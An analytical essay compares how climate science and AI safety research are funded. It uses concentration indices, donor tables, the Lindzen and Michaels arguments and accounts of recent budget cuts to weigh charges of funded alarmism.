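# How climate science and AI safety research are funded, and what the differences mean for charges of alarmism

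## The charge of funded alarmism in two fields

Climate science is the study of how the Earth's climate works and how it responds to greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes evaluation (testing what a system can do and tends to do), alignment (making a system pursue the aims its developers intend) and policy work. Researchers in both fields warn of harms that lie largely in the future. Government agencies in many countries pay for most climate research. Outside the AI companies, a few philanthropies fund AI safety research, and they say openly that they think the danger is large.

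Critics have accused both fields of alarmism for money. The general charge is that funders reward findings of danger, so researchers report more danger than there is.

### Three readings of the charge

That sentence can mean at least three things, and they differ in who has done something wrong.

On the dishonesty reading, researchers know that a danger is small but adjust data or withhold results to keep their grants. On the accommodation reading, nobody falsifies anything, but researchers choose topics and wording to please funders. They study the worst case rather than the likely one, and write "catastrophic" where "costly" would be adequate. On the selection reading, researchers report what they believe, and would believe it without the funding, but funders have chosen people who already agreed with them. If half the qualified researchers think a danger is grave and half think it is minor,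 and four in five grants go to the first half, most of the published work will present the danger as grave. This is a selection effect of funding, in which the funders' choice of people and methods changes a field's overall findings without any individual altering a result.

An audit that cleared every researcher of fraud would refute the charge of dishonesty, but it would not show whether funding selects for alarm. Much of the dispute in both fields confuses these two charges. Critics who have some evidence of selection accuse researchers of lying, and defenders rebut that accusation and treat the whole matter as settled.

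None of the readings, even if true, shows that the danger is small, but funding can change how much a warning should affect someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose a researcher gives a catastrophe a probability of 10% before seeing a study's results. This is the researcher's risk prior. Suppose also that the field would report danger 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. A report of danger is then three times as likely if the danger is real, and by Bayes' rule it raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If funding pushes the rate of false alarms from 30% to 80%, the same report raises the probability only to about 11%, which makes it very weak evidence of danger even though the danger itself has not changed.

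### The climate version

The best-known accuser of climate science is Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Global Warming*, a 1992 article for a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, he wrote that his colleague Reginald Newell had lost a National Science Foundation grant in the winter of 1989. According to Lindzen, Newell's data analyses were failing to show net warming over the past century, and reviewers had suggested that such results were dangerous to humanity. If the story is accurate, it is a case of selection by fellow scientists who reviewed the proposal, but it concerns a single grant and comes from a friend of the applicant. Lindzen aimed the charge of self-interest mainly at environmental lobbying groups, which by his figures employed about 50,000 people and used global warming to raise funds.

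By 2006 Lindzen was arguing that climate alarm and research funding feed each other. He made the argument in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which a reader copied into the comments at RealClimate (2006), a blog run by climate scientists. In his account, scientists make ambiguous statements, people with an interest in alarm exaggerate them, the political stakes rise, and policymakers pay for more research, which leads to more alarm. As evidence, he cited the US climate research budget, which had grown from a few hundred million dollars before 1990 to $1.7 billion. He also said that dissenters had lost their grants. The budget growth is weak evidence, because spending would also have grown if the government had been responding sensibly to a real problem.

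The climate scientists at RealClimate replied that they knew of no evidence that alarmism improves anyone's chances of getting a grant, and that, if anything, continued uncertainty drives funding decisions. A point-by-point reply on RealClimate added that the most alarmed scientists were not asking for more research money, but wanted money spent on fuel efficiency and carbon-free energy. This is a good argument against the loop Lindzen described. The point about uncertainty is weaker than it looks, because the best pitch for a grant is surely a danger that might be enormous and that nobody yet understands.

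Lindzen (2008) made a similar argument in *Climate Science*. He argued that American scientists once thought the public supported them out of gratitude for useful discoveries, but by the end of the 1960s had come to think the support rested on fear. Fear, unlike gratitude, rewards scientists for keeping a problem alive rather than solving it. Lindzen conceded that this "may not constitute corruption *per se*" and only makes the system vulnerable to it. Yet in the abstract he also promises to show scientists adjusting data and theory to suit political positions, so the paper combines an argument about incentives with an accusation of misconduct. He kept up the charge for years. Bastasch (2015), in *Top MIT Scientist*, quotes him on the billions of dollars "poured into studies supporting climate alarm".

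Patrick Michaels, a climatologist then at the Cato Institute, proposed a more complex mechanism in *State-Funded Science*, a 2013 essay for Cato Unbound. He imagined a congressional hearing at which the head of NASA must say whether global warming deserves another billion dollars. The administrator says yes, because calling the problem exaggerated would soon mean losing the job, and then asks department heads for programmes. Under the same pressure, they ask their scientists for proposals, and no scientist proposes to show that the issue is minor. The resulting papers go to reviewers who depend on the same funding and have little reason to block bad news. This mechanism doesn't require anyone to lie, but it does require a single funder, and Michaels wrote that the federal government was virtually the sole provider of research funding. That claim is about the United States, and glaciologists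 in Germany or Japan do not answer to the head of NASA.

Michaels also tried to test the idea. He sorted 115 climate articles, published in *Science* and *Nature* over 13 months in 2006 and 2007, by whether they made the outlook better or worse. He counted 83 as worse, 9 as better and 23 as neutral or unclear. He reasoned that if new findings were as likely to be good news as bad, the 92 clear cases should behave like tosses of a fair coin. The probability of nine or fewer heads in 92 tosses is about 2 in 10 million billion.

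Michaels's count shows a real imbalance, but a coin toss is the wrong model for it. Revisions to an unbiased forecast should average out to zero, yet they need not split evenly between up and down, since many small upward revisions can offset a few large downward ones. The papers are also not independent, because several may rest on the same new measurements. A run of bad news would also appear if the earlier estimates had been too low, or if the editors of two famous journals liked striking results. Michaels had no comparison group of studies with other sources of money, so his count cannot tie the imbalance to funding.

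### The AI version

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he meant a network of wealthy donors from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The donors had spent about $1 billion, which Sacks called "propaganda money". As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

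The poll is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many ways besides their philanthropists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a sharper objection to Roytburg. He argued that most people who fear AI fear cheating, bias and job losses, while the donors worry about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If the donors did pay to change public opinion, they failed to make most people share their main concern. Adelstein also pointed out that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

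Sacks was talking about public mood, whereas Lindzen and Michaels were talking about research. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic (Freethink, *Nirit Weiss-Blatt*), makes the AI charge closest to theirs. Sacks had taken the billion-dollar figure from her work. She maps the organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, traces their money to a small circle of donors, and concludes that the network was built from the top down. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving that same month, was by far the largest donor on her map. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. A spokesperson told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

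In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a larger tally of about $2.88 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. The total combines past grants, transfers between organisations, and projected commitments. Including both a transfer and the grants later made from it counts the same money twice, and projected commitments are unspent and may never arrive. The $2.88 billion is therefore neither an annual budget nor a record of spending to date, and the increase from $1 billion does not mean that spending nearly tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving's share is more informative than the total, though it is calculated from the same mixture.

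By then the charge had spread. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reported that Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op" and that the researcher Parker Thayer saw it as a well-funded publicity operation. Thayer noted that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another major donor to AI safety, both hold investments in Anthropic. In late October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argued instead that alarm serves the AI companies themselves. It contrasted them with cigarette makers, who once defended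 their product by sowing doubt about its dangers and calling for more research, whereas the AI companies, it said, flood public debate with talk of future risks.

One reply to the charge has been to examine the accusers' own funding. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X attacking AI safety advocates. He identified dozens of accounts behind them and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Posts in all nine categories spiked just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-aligned political groups such as Leading the Future. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are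 also spreading the message about AI risk, and that some loud critics have no known industry ties.

His analysis appeared in Model Republic, a publication linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, so it comes from a party to the dispute. Johnston also found the accounts by searching for the attacks, which can show that industry-linked people were prominent among the attackers but not how much of the criticism would have existed without them. Model Republic's later investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not disclose the payments.

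Both sides of the AI dispute now have political money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put the initial backing of Leading the Future at more than $100 million, and reported that by October political committees favouring AI safety had also become major funders. Sacks, who has left the White House, has launched his own political committee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Funding was similarly questioned on both sides early in the climate dispute, when readers of RealClimate responded to Lindzen by asking who paid him. The question is fair, and it weakens the position of anyone who treats a paid opinion as a refuted one, but it doesn't clear the accused field, since both sides can have a funding problem at once.

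### Who does the research

Universities, national laboratories and mission agencies do most climate research. Mission agencies are government bodies that fund research to serve their own tasks, such as forecasting weather or running satellites. American examples include NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) coordinates and adds up US federal agencies' spending on climate research. Other countries have their own institutions, such as the Met Office in Britain and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, and their own climate models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which produces the field's best-known reports, assesses published research but does none itself.

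AI safety research has a more mixed set of employers. Some researchers work in universities or in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on safety teams that study the products of the company that pays them. The rest work at nonprofits, which are the main targets of the charge of funded alarmism. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one of these nonprofits, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat donors to this work as a distinct philanthropic sector. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, also funds global health charities. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) put its commitments to those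 recommended by the evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, more than twice what Weiss-Blatt's tally attributes to it for AI.

### Three features to test

The charge of funded alarmism could be more serious in AI safety than in climate science because AI safety has few funders, few independent researchers replicating its results, and grantmakers who give money to advance a cause.

Funder concentration is how far a field's money comes from its largest few sources. The usual measure is the concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If funder *i* pays a share *s*ᵢ of the total, the index is

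H = Σ *s*ᵢ²

and it equals 1 when a single funder pays for everything. One divided by H is the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. Four funders paying a quarter each give H = 0.25 and an effective number of 4. Let one of them pay 70% and the others 10% each, and H rises to 0.52 while the effective number falls to about 1.9, though the list still has four names on it. Concentration matters for the selection reading because a researcher whom the dominant funder turns down may have nowhere else to apply.

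An independent replicator is a team that can repeat or test a result without relying on the original team's money, data or goodwill. Lindzen complained in his 2006 article that the climatologist Michael Mann had refused to release the details of a famous temperature reconstruction, which made it hard for others to check. In AI safety, an outside team may need access to a model that only its developer can grant, and salaries from the same philanthropy that paid for the original study.

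Cause-driven grantmaking means giving grants to reduce a problem the funder already believes is serious, rather than funding whatever research reviewers rate best. Its counterpart is the open call with peer review, in which anyone eligible may apply and other researchers score the proposals. A call for applications can still be cause-driven, because the funder may have judged the problem serious before anyone applies. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start AI safety initiatives, and its web page opens with the statement that the world "is not ready for transformative AI".

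## How many funders pay, and how much depends on the largest

The United States, the target of most accusations about climate money, has no central budget for climate research. Congress created the U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) in 1990 to coordinate research on global change, which includes water, land and ecosystems as well as climate. Congress funds each of the fifteen participating federal departments and agencies separately, and the programme has no authority over how they spend the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), each agency decides which of its activities count, and USGCRP adds up their figures in an annual report. The total for fiscal 2023, the latest year with published figures, was about $4.2 billion.

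### Ten agencies and one Congress

The amounts below are in millions of 2023 dollars. The last row applies the formula for the effective number of funders to each year.

| Agency | 1990 | 2020 | 2023 | Share of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 763 | 1,597 | 1,774 | 41.8% |
| National Science Foundation | 86 | 267 | 836 | 19.7% |
| Commerce (includes the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration) | 28 | 333 | 588 | 13.8% |
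| Energy | 78 | 278 | 380 | 8.9% |
| Interior | 20 | 41 | 252 | 5.9% |
| Agriculture | 33 | 121 | 198 | 4.7% |
| Health and Human Services | – | 11 | 187 | 4.4% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 20 | 20 | 21 | 0.5% |
| Smithsonian Institution | – | 9 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Transportation | – | 0 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 1,028 | 2,677 | 4,247 | |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | |

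NASA's share accounts for 0.17 of the 2023 concentration index of 0.25. In 1990, two years before Lindzen's article for the Cato Institute, NASA provided 74% of the funding, and the effective number of funders was only 1.8.

Some of the spread since 2020 may come from changes in what agencies choose to count. The National Science Foundation's reported spending rose from $267 million to $709 million in a single year, and the Interior Department's from $41 million to $222 million. Relabelling existing work could explain such jumps as well as new research could. The totals also leave out satellites, which would probably raise NASA's share, and the Defense Department, which has not reported recently. Four is therefore likely to be an overestimate.

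All ten agencies, however, get their money from Congress. If Congress is the payer, the index is 1 and American climate research has a single funder. The right count depends on the worry. In Lindzen's account, reviewers at the National Science Foundation ended Reginald Newell's grant. The count by agency is relevant there, because it matters whether Newell could have taken the proposal to NASA or the Energy Department, where other people with other missions would have judged it. Michaels imagined a congressional hearing that put every department under the same pressure, and for political pressure of that kind the correct count is one.

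In 2025 the federal government reportedly cancelled the contract that supported USGCRP's coordination office and dismissed the people writing the next National Climate Assessment. These actions pushed the field away from alarm, so a single government can evidently push a field in either direction.

### Other governments

Congress pays only for the American share of climate research. *The misallocation of climate research funding* (Overland and Sovacool, 2020) uses a database of grants from 333 funding organisations in 37 countries. It estimates that between 1990 and 2018 the natural and technical sciences received about $40 billion for climate research, and the social sciences and humanities about $4.6 billion. Each figure is the mean of a low estimate, from searching grant titles and summaries for 9 climate terms, and a high estimate, from searching for 89. Overland and Sovacool set out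 to show that social science gets too little, and they acknowledge that as social scientists they have an interest in that conclusion.

The same article mentions 4.3 million awards worth $1.3 trillion, but those figures cover research in every field since 1950. Citing $1.3 trillion as the world's spending on climate research would overstate it by a factor of about 30.

The database inflates its count of 333 donors by treating the directorates of the National Science Foundation and the institutes of the US National Institutes of Health as separate donors. But it also leaves out some funding sources, because it covers only competitive grants, and governments in Germany, France and China pay for much of their research through core funding to institutions. Its total of $44.6 billion over 29 years is about $1.5 billion a year for the whole world, while US agencies alone reported $2.7 billion to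 USGCRP for 2010. The two sources define climate research differently, but competitive grants can hardly be most of the money.

Even in a field with hundreds of donors, one can dominate a particular area. In Overland and Sovacool's list of the ten largest funders of social science on climate, the European Commission gave $2.6 billion, more than the other nine combined.

No published dataset seems to give each government's share of all climate research funding, so a world index has to be hypothetical. If Congress paid for half of the research and ten other governments split the rest equally, the index would be 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275, or 3.6 effective funders. Even with this generous guess at the American share, and with each country counted as a single funder, climate science has several independent funders worldwide.

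### The list of AI safety funders

No government office adds up AI safety grants. The nearest equivalent is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list from Manifund, an online grantmaking platform and one of the smaller funders listed. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information. Amounts here are in millions of dollars, as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
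|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mostly donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
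| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Partly Coefficient Giving |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 | The German investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors using its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Donors, with a seed grant from its predecessor |
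| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total is 72%. The index for that year is

H ≈ 0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + … ≈ 0.54

where the terms after the first are Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Macroscopic. That makes about 1.85 effective funders, close to the American climate programme of 1990 counted by agency. For 2026 Coefficient Giving's expected share falls to 54%, the index to 0.33, and the effective number rises to 3.0. The share falls although Coefficient Giving's own spending is growing very fast. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking put its commitments to technical safety, security and training people for the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026.

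The effective number of 3.0 for 2026 is uncertain because it depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. Manifund extrapolated that figure from a statement in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Without the foundation, the effective number is 2.4.

Another fault is that some donors' money appears in more than one row of the table. Moskovitz is supplying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so three rows contain his money. Moving those sums to Coefficient Giving's row and combining Jaan Tallinn's contributions to the other two lowers the figure from 3.0 to 2.9. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation as well lowers it to about 2.3.

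Some rows are not strictly funders. Longview mostly recommends grants to donors who make the final decision, so its $200 million may come from many people who listen to one adviser. Coefficient Giving is also partly an adviser. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that it had directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes. Some money also appears twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants.

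The remaining errors are small or could go in either direction. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown by recipient, found that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI, so the fund's row is slightly too high. Coefficient Giving's row for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, but its public grants database omits some AI grants. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead of $409 million changes the effective number of funders for 2025 from 1.85 to 2.0. Even with these corrections, AI safety philanthropy does not have many funders of comparable size.

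A long list of small donors does little to reduce dependence on the largest funder. Manifund runs a database of AI safety grants that covered over 700 funders in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*. If 700 more funders had each given $50,000 in 2025, they would have added $35 million but raised the effective number of funders only from 1.85 to about 2.1.

### Governments and companies

The bulletin's table leaves out governments and the AI companies' own staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and does its own research, would rank sixth for 2026. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million but didn't state over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*,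 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) converted that to $161 million. At the same rate, the planned £60 million is about $80 million. Adding it to the 2026 list raises the effective number from 3.0 to 3.3.

DSIT also funds the Met Office, whose £327 million for 2026/27 is more than five times the AI Security Institute's planned budget. The comparison is rough because the Met Office forecasts the weather as well as studying climate, but it gives a sense of how new public funding for AI safety is. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA jointly run AI Forge, which funds university work on AI interpretability, control and robustness. Its current round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

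Public money for AI is also mixed with company money more often than public money for climate is. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new government laboratory on AI and biological threats. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The companies' joint grant fund for outside researchers is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* put it at over $10 million, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners,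 and according to Manifund's bulletin it now seems to be winding down.

The biggest gap in the data is what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend on their own safety teams, which they do not appear to publish. If each spent $200 million a year, an illustrative figure, including them would raise the effective number of funders for 2026 from 3.0 to 4.8.

Whether to include company and government spending depends on the charge. Researchers cannot apply to Anthropic's safety team for a grant, although Anthropic might offer them a job, so the philanthropic figure is the right one for the nonprofits that Weiss-Blatt maps. A claim that the whole field's belief in danger depends on Moskovitz's money has to account for the other spending too, because companies and the British government pay for their own research, and some of their researchers also report danger.

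### When the largest funder withdraws

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. It said its leaders had taken on too much and wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. It added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that its own staff had made the decision, not the staff of Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's name at the time).

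Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the affected grantees in a post that accompanied *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, for example, whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures would not fund the work. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* listed other areas known to have lost support, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. So some work lost its funding because the donors disagreed with the professional grantmakers who had judged it worth funding.

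One research group that had studied invertebrates and wild animals later found another foundation to support its insect work through 2026, but had no secure funding for the rest of its work. Good Ventures has since become willing to consider research on digital minds again, as well as a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. The dominant funder may therefore reverse a refusal, and an organisation it refuses may survive, but a small organisation can lose its staff during a funding gap of a year or two.

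Good Ventures' decision to stop funding work on shrimp welfare and digital minds is good evidence that a dominant funder can shrink a line of research for reasons unrelated to its quality. It does little to show a bias towards alarm, because nothing in its announcement suggests that Good Ventures was dropping people who had found AI to be safe.

AI safety depends more on its largest funder than American federal climate spending does. If Coefficient Giving had cut a tenth of its AI grants in 2025, the other funders on Manifund's list would have had to give 26% more to replace the money. If NASA had cut a tenth of its climate spending in 2023, the other American agencies would have had to spend about 7% more. On 2026 projections, the AI safety figure falls to 12% if the OpenAI Foundation's money arrives and goes to the same kind of work.

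In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving conceded that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to respond when more capable AI systems made technical safety research more useful, while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research. It also said that conservative policy groups might be good investments but might not suit Good Ventures.

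This is a candid admission, but it comes in an appeal for donors whom Coefficient Giving offers to advise. By then it was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety. The concentration index counts each of them as a separate payer, so if they all follow the same recommendations, the index falls without any increase in the number of independent judgements.

According to the same article, many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Such a limit protects them from a sudden withdrawal and gives small donors more influence. If an organisation accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor allows it to take another dollar from Good Ventures. But an organisation that cannot find other donors cannot grow, even if its largest supporter is willing to give more.

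Some grantees depend heavily on the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI is a research group that publishes widely used data on AI progress. *Funders*, its public list of larger donations, shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support, after $8.5 million in April 2025. The 2026 grant appears to be the first instalment of a three-year, $68 million renewal that Coefficient Giving announced in September. Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. No other funder in the bulletin's 2025 column could have replaced either grant without giving up most of its other work.

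### Two Coefficient Givings

An adviser to wealthy donors generalizes these worries, arguing that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice the size. The adviser compares the current situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, who can set terms because sellers have nowhere else to go. Grantees are in a similar position when no other funder could become their main supporter, so on this view the number of funders matters less than whether a second one could take over.

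When one funder dominates a field, one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. Staff start to anticipate that judgement, and the adviser reports sitting in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think. This is a mild form of the accommodation described in the previous section, and it can happen without any instruction from the funder. The field is also vulnerable if its dominant funder stops giving. It experienced this on a smaller scale in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its philanthropic fund, which had given AI safety roughly $30 million in a few months, closed.

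The essay acknowledges that the adviser, who runs a consultancy and a small fund, would gain from a larger market in philanthropy. It also takes seriously the objections to new foundations. They would compete for a small number of experienced grantmakers, would probably choose worse grants at first, and might accidentally fund the same project twice. The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each act alone, a harmful project goes ahead if even one of them wrongly approves it.

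The trade-off is easy to put into numbers. If each of *n* funders approves a project independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one approves is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each funder independently backs a good project 60% of the time and a harmful one 5% of the time. With two funders, the good project's chance of getting money rises to 84% and the harmful one's to just under 10%. With ten, the good project is almost certain to be funded, but the harmful one has a 40% chance. Moving from one funder to two seems worthwhile unless the harm is very large, but moving from two to ten may not be. The adviser similarly favors a handful of large, professional funders who consult one another over a hundred who each act alone.

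Some evidence suggests that small, separate funders do find promising work early. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four individuals to whom the platform had given grant budgets supplied $143,000 in 2023 to start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation to which Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund chose this success for a fundraising appeal, so it shows only that such early finds are possible. The early backers could start Timaeus, but only the dominant funder could pay for work on Resolution's scale.

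The formula assumes that funders judge independently, which is the weakest part of the case for having more of them. If a second Coefficient Giving hired people with the same training and the same prior beliefs about risk, it would tend to approve and reject the same proposals, so a researcher with an unwelcome question would probably be rejected by both. Existing funders already share people. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

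## Where the funders' money comes from

Funders with little else in common can lose their money together, or come under the same pressure, if that money comes from the same source. NASA and the National Science Foundation choose their grants separately, but Congress funds both. Moskovitz and Tallinn also give separately, but both invested early in Anthropic.

### Congress, the White House and NOAA

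For fiscal 2025 Congress approved $745 million for the Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, the research arm of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Trump administration then planned to spend nearly $100 million less, a cut of about 13%. According to Columbia Law School's *Trump Administration Cuts $100 Million from NOAA’s Research Arm*, agency officials described this as a "down payment" on eliminating the office in fiscal 2026. The office's climate research lost $23 million, a quarter of its budget. Climate research grants lost more than $20 million, and laboratories and institutes that focus on climate lost $18 million. Among other parts of NOAA, the National Ocean Service received $90 million less than Congress had approved, and the satellite division received $76 million less.

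Congress kept the research office that the Trump administration had planned to eliminate, and President Trump signed the law setting the 2026 budgets on January 23, 2026. The law covered commerce, justice and science; energy and water; and the interior and environment (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). This one law therefore set the budgets of NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Commerce, Energy and Interior departments, which together supplied 91% of the climate research spending that USGCRP counted for 2023.

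The administration tried again in April 2026 with its budget request for fiscal 2027. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the request would cut $5.6 billion, or 23%, from NASA, including $3.4 billion from science missions. It would also cut $1.6 billion from NOAA's education grants and climate research programmes, and close the biological research arm of the US Geological Survey. In a fact sheet, the White House promised to end funding for the "globalist climate agenda". The administration said the NOAA education grants "spread environmental alarmism", so the funder itself was now using the charge of alarmism as a reason to cut funding.

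The Senate Appropriations Committee responded in November with a draft that gives NOAA $6.2 billion and NASA $24.9 billion (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who used to work at a NOAA laboratory, found in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026) that the draft keeps NOAA, NASA and the National Science Foundation at or slightly above their 2026 budgets. The committee again refused to eliminate the research office, and its draft continues regional climate programmes that the administration wanted to end. The draft still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

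A concentration index of 1 treats Congress as the only payer and leaves out the White House, which can keep an agency from receiving all the money Congress approves. The administration failed to persuade a Congress controlled by its own party to abolish the research office, but it could still hold back 13% of the approved money.

Ben Santer, a climate scientist who spent about three decades at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says this kind of pressure affected his own research. In Carbon Brief's *Prof Ben Santer*, he recalls that Scott Pruitt, Trump's first nominee to head the Environmental Protection Agency, told the Senate there had been no significant warming since 1998. Santer and his colleagues checked the satellite record and in 2017 published a paper showing that Pruitt was wrong. The Energy Department, Livermore's main funder, complained to the laboratory's director, who warned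 Santer that the administration could cut his funding, which it later did. Santer reduced his own paid hours so that the work could continue and younger colleagues could stay.

Santer's account is nearly the opposite of Lindzen's story about Reginald Newell, whose grant reportedly ended because his data showed too little warming. Santer, too, is describing a single case in which he has a stake, and the link between the paper and the cut is his inference. But he was there, and he says that a complaint came first, then a warning, then the cut. If he is right, his case is evidence against the feedback loop Lindzen described, in which alarming results bring in more money. That loop can only work if the government wants to hear about the danger, and American voters have twice elected a government that didn't want to.

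### Budgets outside Washington

Congress does not fund the Met Office in Britain, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany, or the national programmes of Japan, China and Australia, so the American cuts did not reduce their budgets. Santer is moving to the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia on a five-year British visa, and he expects many American colleagues to leave for Europe, China, Japan or Australia. A researcher who loses American money for studying the human influence on climate can, with some disruption, look for funding from another government.

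Scientists funded by other governments could still lose American data. Santer is worried about satellites such as NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory, which measures carbon dioxide from space. He hopes other space agencies are making contingency plans, but says a replacement takes years to design and launch. Measurements missed in the meantime cannot be made later.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

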